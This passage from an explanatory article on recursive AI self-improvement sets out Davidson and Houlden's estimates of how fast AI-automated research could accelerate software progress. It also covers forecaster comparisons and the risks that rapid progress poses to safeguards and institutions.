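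The new kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind would not get its abilities from training data and would need very little compute to go from random weights to human-level ability. Researchers could then test a new version quickly, without a $100 million training run, so progress could be very sudden. On this view, an AI that kept improving the code of language models would soon have few gains left to find, and most of the sudden progress would come after a human or an AI replaced that code with something else.

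Today's trial-and-error loops may be badly suited to finding such a replacement, because reaching it may require some edits that don't raise the score. An AI good enough to propose a new paradigm could find it, but the loops people have tested so far are weak evidence that an AI will.

### A burst without an explosion

Even if *r* is below 1, the loop could still bring enormous changes. When AI takes over all the research, progress speeds up immediately, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden estimate this initial speed-up at 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×.

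Suppose software efficiency had been growing by a factor of 3.2 a year, doubling about every seven months, and then AI made research eight times as fast. The first doubling would take less than a month. With an *r* of 0.7, each later doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the last, so growth would slow from the start. But after a year, efficiency would still have doubled nearly six times, a gain of about 55× instead of 3.2×.

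Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of the first speed-up, *r* and the distance to the limit, with the stock of chips held constant. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. They think progress 30 times as fast as now would require a new paradigm or extremely distant limits. Forecasters had been more cautious about a similar question in August 2025, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

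Three years of AI progress is a large amount to fit into one year. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a model that could solve hard mathematics problems. At recent rates, effective compute grows about 1,000-fold in three years and about a million-fold in six. Davidson and Houlden illustrate a million-fold increase with a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human experts and thinking at 30 times human speed. The company could end up with 30 million AI researchers that are far better than any expert and think at 120 times human speed.

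Rapid progress would matter even if it then stopped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a company would have less time to develop safeguards for each new system, and that laws and institutions would fall further behind. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with far more capable AI than anyone else. The gains might also be uneven, with rapid progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and little progress in work where nobody can check them.

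A burst of self-improvement could also increase the stock of chips, which was assumed to be fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which its owner can spend on chips for larger training runs and more experiments. This second loop is slower because building chips and data centres takes much longer than editing code. But a burst that had died out for lack of compute could start again when the new chips arrived.
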